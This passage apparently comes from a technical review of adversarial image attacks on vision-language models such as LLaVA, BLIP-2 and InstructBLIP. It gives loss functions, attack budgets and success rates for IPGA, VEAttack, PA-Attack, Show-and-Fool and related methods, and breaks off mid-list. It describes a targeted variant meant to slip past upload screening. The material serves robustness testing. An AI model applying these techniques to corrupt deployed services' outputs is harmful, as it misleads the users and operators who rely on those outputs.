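- The judges received different instructions. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the outputs themselves moved much further in the later test, where their mean CLIP similarity to the target rose by 0.22 instead of 0.05.

Another possible cause is that text matching moves the class token, while LLaVA's decoder receives only patch tokens. This could help explain why LLaVA was harder to attack than BLIP-2 in both studies, since a Q-Former can draw on the class token. It cannot explain the gap between 1.8 and 37.6 percent, because both LLaVA versions use patch tokens. A tester who gets a rate near 2 percent should try short targets and more steps before treating the model as safe.

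### A general-purpose Q-Former as the surrogate

Cao and colleagues also provide the missing test of a known encoder with an unfamiliar connector. Their attack, IPGA, pairs the victim's encoder with a Q-Former that has completed only its first stage of training, which uses images and captions and comes before adaptation to a particular decoder. They call the attack black-box, although the attacker has the victim's encoder.

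IPGA needs no generated image. It changes the source image so that the Q-Former's most relevant query vector resembles the target text, the Q-Former's text-generating half assigns that text a high probability, and a small classifier labels the image and text as a match. It also moves the image away from its original caption and adds text matching at the encoder. In the paper's tests, the text-generation part contributed most.

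| Victim | Connector | IPGA | Text matching alone | Image matching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 87.4% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 75.1% | 59.9% | 66.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 87.2% | 59.9% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA | linear layer | 51.9% | 37.6% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 72 billion parameters | linear layer | 40.4% | 28.7% | 34.2% |

The surrogate Q-Former helped most when the victim model also had one, adding 9 to 18 points to image matching. It added 5 to 6 points on the two LLaVA models. An attacker with the right encoder can therefore often succeed without the right kind of connector. All these tests used the prompt "what is the content of this image?", so they don't measure how well the altered images work under other prompts.

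A variant of the attack is meant to change the answer to one question and leave the others correct. It lets the three query vectors closest to the target text move and penalises movement in the other 29. BLIP-2 gave the attacker's answer to the chosen question 83.3 percent of the time and still answered an unrelated question correctly 85.2 percent of the time. A service that screens uploads with one general question could miss such an image. The paper gives conflicting values for the weight α in this test. Its method section sets α to 1, which keeps only the Q-Former loss, but its list of settings has α at 0, which would remove that loss.

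### Does the type of connector matter for security?

Zhang and colleagues compare two types of connector. A compressed connector, such as the Q-Former, always outputs a small fixed number of vectors. An uncompressed one, such as the two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, outputs vectors in proportion to the number the encoder produces. The LLaVA-1.5 connector outputs 576. Their gray-box attacker, who knows the connector's design but not its weights, can either borrow a connector from a related model or train a substitute with a different language model.

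Their attacks are untargeted and push features away from the original ones, measured either at the encoder's output or at the connector's. If attacking the connector's output does more damage, they conclude that the connector adds a weakness. The table gives scores on 2,000 questions about photographs, for an attacker who has both components' weights and a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean | Attack on encoder output | Attack on connector output |
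|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pooled to 36 vectors | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XXL | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

Attacking the connector's output did more damage on InstructBLIP and slightly less on LLaVA. Averaging neighbouring vectors to reduce LLaVA's count from 576 to 36, close to the Q-Former's 32, did not change the pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the Q-Former's design, not the number of vectors. They recommend uncompressed connectors where security matters, with pooling if the developer needs to save computation.

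In the gray-box tests on four InstructBLIP versions, the average score was 71.5 on clean images and 43.5 after an attack on the encoder alone. Adding one substitute Q-Former trained from scratch lowered the score to 40.4, and adding three lowered it to 38.2. Attacking the public encoder alone therefore caused about nine tenths of the drop seen with one substitute. The substitute is also fairly easy to train, since captioning alone worked almost as well as all three of the usual training tasks.

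These scores understate how much the attacks impair the model's perception of the image, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess. In the *QAVA* tests, InstructBLIP scored 73.8 on yes-or-no questions after one attack, but 22.1 on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. Captions are harder to guess. The gray-box attack by Zhang and colleagues, using a substitute connector, cut the CIDEr score of InstructBLIP's captions from 140.6 to 11.1.

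The comparison between the two model families is weaker evidence than the comparison within each, because InstructBLIP and LLaVA have different encoders and training, and InstructBLIP already lost far more than LLaVA when the attack ignored the connector. A fair test would train both types of connector on the same encoder. Until someone runs that test, a developer has some reason to expect a Q-Former to make a model a few points more vulnerable. There is little reason to treat a two-layer network as a defence, since Mei and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 giving wrong answers after an attack that used only its encoder and no prompt, and IPGA forced the chosen description on half of the images tested against the original LLaVA.

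## Spoiling a description without choosing its replacement

In an untargeted attack on the encoder, the attacker pushes the image's features away from their original values without aiming at those of any other image.

The attacker runs the original image through the encoder once and stores its features. PGD then changes the pixels step by step to make the image's features less similar to the stored ones. This requires no target image, target text or prompt. The attacker adds a little random noise before the first step because the gradient is zero at the original image.

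### Why moving away is easier than reaching a target

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers, (3, 4) for the original image and (4, −3) for a target image. An attack that moves the features to (−4, 3) lowers their cosine similarity with the original to 0, as reaching the target would. Either result is equally good for an untargeted attacker, but (−4, 3) is the worst possible outcome for a targeted one because its cosine similarity with the target is −1.

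A feature vector of two numbers has only two directions perpendicular to it. LLaVA-1.5 has 589,824 feature numbers and so vastly more perpendicular directions, and the attacker can follow whichever is easiest to produce through the encoder. This fits the large gap Zini and colleagues found between untargeted and targeted success rates.

The attacker doesn't choose what the new description says. In one test in *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) made LLaVA describe a dog lying on the ground as a person holding a cellphone, and a dessert as two people standing together.

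### Disturbing the class token

The class token is a natural thing to attack because it summarises the whole image. The attacker minimises

cos( s(x′), s(x) )

where s is the class token, x the original image and x′ the altered one. Mei and colleagues call this baseline AttackVLM-ii, after the transfer attack from which they adapted it.

LLaVA's decoder does not receive the class token, so the attack can only work because the pixel changes that move the class token also move the patch tokens to some extent. This side effect is large enough that attacking the class token alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score on COCO captions from 115.5 to 25.5 at ε = 4/255.

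### VT-Attack: features, relations and semantics

Wang, Cao and colleagues aimed at the patch tokens directly. Their method, VT-Attack, maximises the sum of three terms:

L_features = Σ D( vᵢ(x′), vᵢ(x) )

L_relations = Σ D( vᵢ(x′), mᵢ )

L_semantics = 1 / ( 1 + cos( s(x′), T(t) ) )

Here vᵢ is the i-th patch token, D is either the mean squared difference or the KL divergence (which compares probability distributions), T is CLIP's text encoder, and t is a correct caption of the image.

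The features term pushes each patch token away from its original value. Patch tokens from the same object tend to resemble one another, and the relations term relies on this. A clustering algorithm sorts the original tokens into groups, and mᵢ is the centre of the group that contains token i. The relations term discourages a token from staying close to its old group, which it can do even after moving away from its old value. The semantics term moves the class token away from the caption, so it needs both a caption and a matching text encoder.

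The first two terms overlap more than their names suggest. If D is the squared distance, then for each token

‖v′ − v‖² + ‖v′ − m‖² = 2 ‖v′ − (v + m)/2‖² + a constant

Using both is therefore the same as pushing the token away from the point halfway between its original value and its group's centre.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps. The table shows results for Otter, a vision-language model with a CLIP encoder. The CLIP score compares the caption with the original image, and the other columns give the percentage of outputs that people judged to be factually wrong:

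| Attack on Otter | CLIP score | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 30.8 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Semantics only | 19.3 | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Features only | 18.6 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| Relations only | 17.8 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Features and relations | 17.5 | 89.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| All three | 16.8 | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

The human judgments and the noise control make this stronger evidence than a fall in an average score. About 9 percent of captions were wrong with noise alone, compared with 91 percent under the full attack, so the attack accounts for roughly 82 percentage points.

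The semantics attack, which acts on the class token, spoiled captions almost as often as the attacks on patch tokens, but it did less than half as well on general questions, such as whether the image contains a pen. A caption can go wrong when the model misidentifies the main subject, but the patch tokens may still hold enough detail to answer a narrow question. A tester who checks only captions could miss this difference.

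Combining the terms brought small gains. The clearest reason to keep the semantics term is that it alone did not become less effective on images with many separate objects or regions. But the attacker has to drop it if the encoder has no matching text encoder, as with the model mPLUG-Owl2.

The attacked models also had higher perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the words it generates and is 1 when the model gives every word a probability of 1. LLaVA's perplexity rose from 1.7 on clean images to 4.5 on attacked ones, while BLIP-2's rose only from 2.4 to 3.0.

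### VEAttack: patch tokens alone

Mei and colleagues removed the caption, the text encoder and the clustering. VEAttack minimises

cos( V(x′), V(x) )

where V(x) is the set of patch tokens. The attack ran for 100 steps on 500 images per task, against LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B, another open vision-language model. The table gives mean scores over the three models at ε = 4/255:

| Task | Measure | Clean | Class token | VT-Attack | VEAttack |
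|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | CIDEr | 104.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k captions | CIDEr | 71.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images | accuracy | 33.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions | accuracy | 66.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 36.3 |
| POPE, whether an object is present | F1 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 49.0 |

The paper gives 45.0 for the class-token attack on POPE, the same figure it gives for VQAv2. The 55.8 here is the average of the three models' scores.

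A fall in score from 104.8 to 5.8 means almost nothing in the captions still matched what people wrote. VEAttack was the strongest attack on four of the five tasks, although VT-Attack ran for ten times as many steps. The clean scores come from the full datasets and the attacked ones from 500-image samples, but that cannot explain such a large drop.

Just ten steps caused a reduction of 84.4 percent, so a tester can screen a model with a short run before a full test. Budgets above 8/255 added little. Mei and colleagues suspect that changes in the encoder's output stop carrying over fully to the connector's output. Caption scores may also already be too close to zero to fall much further.

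The choice of similarity measure mattered a great deal. These are the scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Measure in the loss | COCO, CIDEr | VQAv2, accuracy | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 39.6 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| KL divergence | 34.3 | 33.2 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

In Mei and colleagues' own figures, KL divergence did better than cosine similarity on VQAv2, although they write that cosine similarity was best throughout. VT-Attack, which can use KL divergence, also did best on VQAv2, so KL divergence may be what disrupts answers to general questions.

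They attribute the poor result with Euclidean distance to the attack concentrating on a few entries of each token, which the connector may not respond to much. Another possibility is that the attack increases the distance by lengthening tokens without changing their direction. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Zini and colleagues did very well with a squared difference at a budget three times as large, so one weak result with that measure doesn't show that a model is robust. A tester should try at least two measures.

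### Does the change get through the connector?

VEAttack never looks beyond the encoder, so its success depends on the connector passing the change on. Proposition 1 in the paper says that a connector made of a single matrix W, like the original LLaVA's, must do so. If the attack changes the patch tokens by ΔZ, the connector's output changes by W · ΔZ, and

‖W · ΔZ‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall length of the change and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the smallest factor by which W can multiply the length of a vector. The proof applies this factor to each token's change and adds up the results.

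Mei and colleagues measured the matrix's smallest singular value as 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so multiplying a change of length 10 by the matrix gives a change of length at least 5.97. The smallest singular value can be above zero because LLaVA expands each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which leaves room to keep every change distinct.

But the proof does not cover the model they measured. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer connector, and the nonlinear step between the layers can turn two different inputs into nearly the same output, so one matrix's singular value gives no guarantee for the whole network. A Q-Former fits the assumption even less. It compresses the features so much that some changes must disappear, so no bound of this kind can hold for every possible change.

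The measurements are more convincing than the proof. Mei and colleagues found that VEAttack changed the features both before and after the connector, and that both changes grew with the budget.

### A changed feature need not change the caption

Even a large change in the connector's output does not guarantee a wrong description. *PA-Attack* gives the example of asking for the colour of a zebra. The decoder can answer "black and white" from what it learned about zebras in training, regardless of what the features contain.

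Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, looked for this effect inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They ran a targeted attack on 200 COCO images at ε = 16/255, trying to make the model write "A coconut." The attack met their definition of success on only 38. They then estimated, at different points in the model, how highly it ranked "coconut" among the 152,064 entries in its vocabulary.

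At the connector's output, "coconut" had moved up the ranking by an average of 5,724 places for the successful images and 3,619 for the resistant ones. By the decoder's last layer, it was still 3,754 places higher than on clean images for the successful images, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the decoder suppressed the false signal.

That is a plausible reading, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target caption. The features of the successful images also moved about 60 percent further towards the target, so the encoder may have contributed to the outcome. In another measurement, "coconut" had the same rank for all 200 images, clean or altered, which suggests that the calculation did not use the image.

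The result also applies less to untargeted attacks. Suppressing "coconut" defeats an attacker who needs that word, but an untargeted attacker benefits from any error. In practice, testers should not report feature distance as a success rate. They also need to score the outputs.

### How far a class-token attack moves the patch tokens

Proposition 2 compares the two choices of target. It states that

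(effect of attacking the class token) / (effect of attacking the patch tokens) ≤ (3 + e) / √n

where the effect is the change in the connector's output, n is the number of patch tokens and e is a small correction. For 256 patch tokens the limit is about 3/16, or 0.19.

The 3 comes from following a change through one attention layer, the part of an encoder that mixes information between tokens. Each output token is its own input plus a weighted average of all n + 1 inputs. Assume all the weights equal 1/(n + 1) and the layer's matrix does not lengthen vectors.

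1. The attack moves the class token's output by a length of 1. Tracing this back to the layer's inputs changes the class token's input by about 1 and each patch's input by about 1/(n + 1).
2. Going forward again, each patch's output changes by about 1/(n + 1) through its own input. It changes by the same amount through the class token, which moved by 1 but has a weight of only 1/(n + 1). The patches together add about 1/(n + 1) more.
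3. Each patch token therefore moves by at most about 3/(n + 1). The combined length over n patches is √n · 3/(n + 1), or roughly 3/√n.

The proposition then compares this with an attack that moves the patch tokens by a combined length of 1.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful:

- The layer's matrix does lengthen vectors. Mei and colleagues measured a factor of up to 1.23, which replaces the 3 with 2 × 1.23 + 1.23² = 3.97. The limit for 256 tokens is then about 4/16.
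- Attention is not uniform. The follow-up method, PA-Attack, works by exploiting the differences in how much attention the class token pays to each patch.
- The proof follows one layer and assumes that the earlier ones leave the size of the change as it was. It also leaves out the other operations within a layer.
- The last step divides one minimum effect by another, which does not limit the ratio of the actual effects. A valid limit would also multiply by the ratio of the connector's largest and smallest singular values. If that ratio were 6, the limit would be 18/16, and the proposition would no longer show that either attack is stronger.
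- It assumes that both attacks move their chosen tokens equally far. A real attacker has a fixed pixel budget, which may move one class token much further than it moves hundreds of patch tokens.

The 3/16 figure is therefore a rough reason to prefer attacking patch tokens, but it predicts the damage poorly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255, the class-token attack lowered the COCO score by 90.0 points and the patch-token attack lowered it by 108.4, so the class-token attack did about five sixths as much damage.

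The experiment that changes only the attacked tokens is better evidence:

| Tokens attacked on LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Both | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Patch tokens were the best target in every column, and their advantage was largest at the smaller budget. Including the class token weakened the attack, presumably because it used part of the budget to change a token that the decoder never receives.

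The choice is less clear when the connector does receive the class token. On MiniGPT-4, whose Q-Former can use it, the class-token attack cut CIDEr from 94.0 to 5.4 at ε = 8/255, while VEAttack cut it to 10.0. The paper's text gives 13.7 instead of 10.0, so the exact gap is uncertain. VEAttack did slightly better on three of the other four caption scores. On mPLUG-Owl2, attacking patch tokens was clearly better, with a CIDEr of 40.4 compared with 71.6 for the class-token attack. A tester should find out which tokens reach the decoder and, if the class token is among them, run both attacks.

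### Why answers suffered less than captions

At ε = 4/255, VEAttack cut the mean COCO caption score by 94.5 percent, TextVQA accuracy by 75.7 percent and VQAv2 accuracy by 45.2 percent. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the decoder divides its attention. When the model wrote captions, the average attention from its output words was 0.10 to the image tokens and 0.35 to the instruction. For VQAv2 answers, the figures were 0.08 and 0.47.

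The difference for the image tokens is small, and attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on. Guessing may explain more. It probably kept yes-or-no scores high in the QAVA tests on InstructBLIP. It would also explain why scores fell much further on TextVQA than on VQAv2, although both consist of questions, because a model that can no longer use the image can hardly guess the wording on a sign.

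Drops in different caption scores are not comparable. On the same attacked COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, CIDEr fell by 94 percent, METEOR by 61 percent and ROUGE-L, another word-overlap score, by 46 percent. Captioning looks much more fragile than question answering partly because the comparison uses CIDEr for captioning.

POPE needs particular care. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that ignored the image and said "yes" to a fraction q of them would score

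F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

A model that answers by coin toss would score 50. VEAttack's mean of 49.0 could therefore mean that the models had lost all useful information about which objects were present, even though the score fell by little more than a third.

### PA-Attack: prototypes and attention weights

An attack that only moves features away from the original can spoil one part of a description and leave the rest intact. In an example from *PA-Attack*, LLaVA-1.5-7B still described a man walking after a class-token attack, so it correctly answered a question about whether someone was crossing the street. PA-Attack made the model describe a clock and answer the question incorrectly.

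The paper traces the problem to attacks that focus mostly on a few patch tokens. Its remedy first chooses a direction for the attack to move in. The attacker runs 3,000 other photographs through the encoder, sorts their features into 20 clusters and averages each cluster to get a prototype. The prototype least similar to the original image sets the direction. The attack is still untargeted, since a prototype blends many photographs and the attacker has no particular description in mind.

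The second change gives some patches more weight. The complete attack maximises

Σ wⱼ [ −cos( vⱼ(x′), vⱼ(x) ) + λ cos( vⱼ(x′), pⱼ ) ]

where pⱼ is the prototype's j-th token and λ, set to 1, balances moving away from the original against moving towards the prototype. The weight wⱼ is proportional to exp(20 aⱼ), where aⱼ is the attention that the class token pays to patch j in the encoder's middle layer. A patch with 0.05 more attention than another gets about 2.7 times its weight.

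Attention shifts as the image changes, so the attack runs for 50 steps, recalculates the attention weights from the altered image and runs for another 100. The paper's final formula has an extra minus sign that reimplementations should omit, because under the paper's update rule it would pull the features back towards the original.

The table gives the average percentage by which each attack reduced the scores of the same three models at ε = 4/255:

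| Task | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| TextVQA | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| VQAv2 | 43.7 | 47.9 |
| POPE | 35.2 | 52.4 |
| Mean | 68.4 | 75.1 |

PA-Attack adds very little on captions because VEAttack had already removed nearly all of the score. PA-Attack's headline figure of 75.1 percent is a mean across different tasks, so it does not measure the effect on captioning specifically.

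About half of the gain in the mean comes from POPE, where the gain may not reflect more damage. PA-Attack lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's F1 to 27.9. A model that answered without using the image would get the same score if it answered "yes" to 19 percent of the questions. PA-Attack may just have made the model answer "no" more often than VEAttack did. Reporting accuracy and the share of "yes" answers would show whether this was the case.

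Part of the remaining gain comes from running 150 steps instead of 100. The paper tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by giving the plain patch-token attack the same number of steps:

| Reduction in score, percent | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, 100 steps | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| Plain attack, 150 steps | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| Prototypes and weights, 150 steps | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
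| With recalculated weights, 150 steps | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 |

With equal steps, the additions add about 2 points on captions and 8 on questions. Attention weights without a prototype made almost no difference to captions. Clustering is not essential either, because moving towards the plain average of the guidance photographs gave a mean reduction of 81.8 percent over three tasks, against 82.9 percent for the least similar prototype. Moving towards the single most similar photograph gave only 61.4 percent because it kept the features close to where they started.

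The attacker's guidance images do not have to resemble the photographs under attack. Prototypes made from scanned documents gave a mean reduction of 91.1 percent across the two captioning tasks and TextVQA, compared with 92.8 percent for prototypes made from ordinary photographs.

Newer models resisted the attacks better. With twice the budget and 300 steps, PA-Attack achieved a mean reduction of 38.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, and VEAttack achieved 33.4 percent. None of those tests involved captions, which had been by far the easiest outputs to spoil on the older models, so the 38 percent is not a reliable estimate of how much the attack would degrade the newer models' captions.

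## Comparison with full access and with query-only access

An attacker with full access to the model can target the words of the caption directly instead of the encoder's features. To get a tank captioned as an ambulance by feature matching, an attacker tries to remove every difference between the features of the two images, including differences that have no effect on the caption. With the decoder's weights, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the probability of the word "ambulance" and use the whole perturbation budget to raise that probability. An attacker who can only submit images and read captions has no gradients and must search by trial and error.

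### Raising the probability of each chosen word

Let S₁ … S_N be the words of the target caption, x′ the altered image and q the prompt, if the model takes one. The white-box attacker minimises the token-level loss

L(x′) = − Σ log p(Sₜ | x′, q, S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

At each position, the decoder receives the earlier words of the target caption instead of the words it generated. If every target word is then the most likely next word, a decoder that always picks the most likely word will produce the target caption exactly.

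Suppose the decoder gives "a", "white" and "ambulance" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, which add 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss. Raising "ambulance" from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 2.30, whereas making both of the other words certain would lower it by only 0.80. Minimizing the loss therefore mostly means raising the probability of the least likely word.

This attack requires no target image, so it avoids semantic loss. For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the same loss for a correct caption, which is how Mei and colleagues define white-box attacks.

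A variant uses the decoder's raw scores for words, called logits. For each position it adds

max( −κ, z_rival − z_target )

where z_target is the target word's logit, z_rival is the highest logit of any other word and κ is a safety margin. If the target word scores 5 and its best rival 7, the term is 2. Once the target word leads by κ, the term stops falling and the attack works on the other words. Nothing is gained by pushing a word from likely to almost certain.

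### Show-and-Fool: whole captions and keywords

Show-and-Fool, the method in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, uses the logit loss. It has no fixed budget and instead minimises

c · L(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where x is the original image. The weight c starts at 1 and grows tenfold until the attack succeeds. A short search then looks for a smaller c that still works, to keep the change small.

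The tests used 1,000 COCO photographs and the captioning model Show-and-Tell. Each target was a caption the model had given to another photograph, and the attack succeeded only if the new caption matched it exactly. In the keyword tests, the new caption had to contain every chosen word, in any order.

| Goal | Success | Average distortion, ‖x′ − x‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |
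| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 |

Pixel values in this study run from −1 to 1. If the images were 299 × 299 pixels, the usual input size for Show-and-Tell's encoder, a distortion of 2.21 means that each value typically changes by about half an 8-bit step. Saving the images as ordinary 8-bit files could undo part of such a small change through rounding, so a replication should score the saved files.

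For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to being the model's first choice. Two keywords, such as "dog" and "cat", may both be strong candidates for the second word, but only one can go there. The attack therefore excludes other keywords from a position once one keyword occupies it. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the attack made the model caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

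Forcing three keywords into the caption took more distortion than forcing a whole caption, so a looser goal does not always allow a smaller change to the image. One possible reason is that the keyword attack works from the model's current caption, which keeps changing as the attack alters the image.

Aafaq and Akhtar attacked the same captioning model through its encoder alone and also counted exact matches. Their success rate was 31.9 percent at a smaller distortion budget and 64.1 percent at the largest, compared with 95.8 percent for Show-and-Fool. Even the smaller budget allows a distortion of up to 26 for a 299 × 299 image, more than ten times Show-and-Fool's average. Access to the decoder therefore seems to help a great deal in producing the exact target caption. The gap probably overstates this benefit, though, because Aafaq and Akhtar trained a generator on a whole class of images,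 while Show-and-Fool optimised each image separately.

Show-and-Fool took 38 seconds per image for 1,000 steps on a single consumer graphics card. The search for c has five rounds, so a full attack would take about three minutes if every round ran to the end.

The high success rate applies to the kinds of sentences the model already writes. According to the paper, a model that never saw a passive sentence in training cannot produce one, and the chosen targets did not include such cases.

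### Fixing words in place

*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), published a year after Show-and-Fool, let the attacker specify the words at particular positions in the caption and leave the rest free. With the target "A bird is [blank] over a [blank] of water", one altered photograph produced the caption "A bird is sitting over a truck of water."

The probability of the fixed words is a sum over every possible filling of the gaps:

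P(fixed words) = Σ P(fixed words, free words)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three gaps, the sum has a trillion terms. Xu and colleagues' main method, GEM, keeps only the three most likely words for each gap, which leaves 27 combinations. GEM alternates between estimating which words will fill the gaps and altering the image to make the fixed words more likely. A second method, latent SSVM, also lowers the probability of the strongest competing caption.

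They attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell with 1,000 COCO photographs and five targets for each. An attack succeeded if all the fixed words appeared in the right positions:

| Fixed words | GEM, success | GEM, distortion | Latent SSVM, success | Latent SSVM, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% | 5.17 |
| All but one | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% | 5.46 |
| All but two | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% | 5.71 |
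| All but three | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% | 5.87 |
| Three | 89.2% | 3.66 | 70.8% | 5.87 |
| Two | 86.2% | 3.56 | 73.1% | 5.68 |
| One | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% | 5.25 |

The fall from 99.3 to 56.0 percent looks odd, because a caption that matches the whole target also has the fixed words in place. An attacker could fill the gaps with words and run the whole-caption attack, so the lower rates reflect the difficulty of the search and do not show that the model resists partial targets. A tester who wants to know whether an attacker can fix three words should try both approaches and report the better result.

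Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so the distortions must be doubled before they are compared with Show-and-Fool's. The two studies also used different encoders, so even the doubled figures do not show which attack is more efficient.

### One pattern for many images

Both attacks targeted captioning models with recurrent decoders, which transformers have since replaced. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a transformer-based model, with a single pattern meant to work on any photograph.

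Parekh had white-box access and used 20 photographs to make each pattern. The method picks the patches that most often receive the highest attention across those photographs, then adjusts their pixels to minimise the token-level loss. Every target had the form "a picture of a" followed by a chosen term. Changing 7 of 577 patches, about 1.2 percent of the image, succeeded 94 to 96 percent of the time.

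The attack limits how many patches it changes but not how much their pixels can change, so this success rate is not comparable with one measured under a pixel-change limit of 8/255. The result is also narrower than Show-and-Fool's because the targets are short and fixed in form rather than whole captions.

### Effect and cost on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Mei and colleagues compared two kinds of untargeted attack, white-box and encoder-only, on the same vision-language model. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and the ensemble combines several white-box attacks.

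| Attack | Access | COCO, CIDEr | COCO, hours | Flickr30k, CIDEr | TextVQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 1.3 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| APGD | whole model | 13.1 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble | whole model | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | encoder | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | encoder | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

The rows differ in attack budget and in the images used. APGD and the first VEAttack row both appear to use 4/255. The ensemble's budget is less certain, although Mei and colleagues took their budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 from earlier white-box work. VEAttack at 4/255 ran on 500 random images, while the clean scores and the 8/255 row cover the full datasets. The white-box attacks also ran on subsets, which may not be the same 500 images.

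Mei and colleagues estimated the white-box times by scaling up from a subset to the full dataset. VEAttack's 8.5 hours also looks scaled up. Elsewhere they give 51 minutes 38 seconds for the attack on COCO, and ten times that is 8.6 hours, which fits scaling from 500 images to 5,000. If so, VEAttack took about 6 seconds per image, APGD 18 and the ensemble 30.

Mei and colleagues say that VEAttack is about eight times faster than the ensemble, but that figure comes from the 8/255 row, which has a larger budget and half the steps. At 4/255 and 100 steps, VEAttack is about five times faster than the ensemble and three times faster than APGD.

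APGD damaged the captions less than VEAttack did, despite having more access. An attacker with the whole model also has the encoder and could run VEAttack, so the extra access cannot be a disadvantage. APGD used that access poorly, possibly because lowering the probability of one correct caption still lets the model generate another.

The ensemble was the strongest attack, but on COCO it lowered CIDEr only 4 points further than VEAttack did, and both scores were near zero. Access to the decoder therefore added little to the attack on captions in this comparison. It mattered more for questions about text in images, where the ensemble reduced accuracy to zero and VEAttack reduced it to about 10 percent.

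Mei and colleagues also tried adding the decoder's internal states to VEAttack's loss. At 4/255, the COCO score rose from 7.1 to 7.3, slightly worse for the attacker, while the Flickr30k score fell from 6.3 to 5.4, which is better for the attacker. The run took more than three hours instead of less than one. This version does not use the token-level loss, so the results do not show whether combining that loss with VEAttack would work better.

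### What happens when the question changes

A token-level attack depends on the prompt and answer the attacker intended. To see how much this matters, Mei and colleagues made images for one task and tested them on others. The questions in OK-VQA require outside knowledge.

| Images made with | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2, accuracy | OK-VQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
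| APGD for COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack, no particular task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both sets of questions, APGD did more damage than VEAttack when the attacker had prepared for that set, and less when the attacker had prepared for something else. The QAVA tests on InstructBLIP showed a similar pattern for the attack through the whole model. So full access helps most when the attacker also knows the prompt. An attacker who uploads an image to a service with a secret prompt may do better by attacking only the encoder, even if the decoder is public.

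These comparisons do not cover targeted attacks, so the best evidence that the decoder helps an attacker choose the caption's wording still comes from the older captioning models.

### Ask, Attend, Attack: searching with captions alone

Some query-only attackers can see the probability of each output word. Zeng and colleagues assume a more restricted attacker who sees only the finished caption. Their attack, Ask, Attend, Attack, has three stages:

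1. Ask. The attacker chooses a theme, such as "photograph", and submits many randomly altered copies of the image. The search keeps the copies whose captions come closest to the theme and collects nouns, verbs and adjectives from those captions. The attacker then writes a target text with the collected words.
2. Attend. A public image classifier produces a map of the image regions most relevant to the target text. The attack allows larger changes in those regions and smaller ones elsewhere, which narrows the search.
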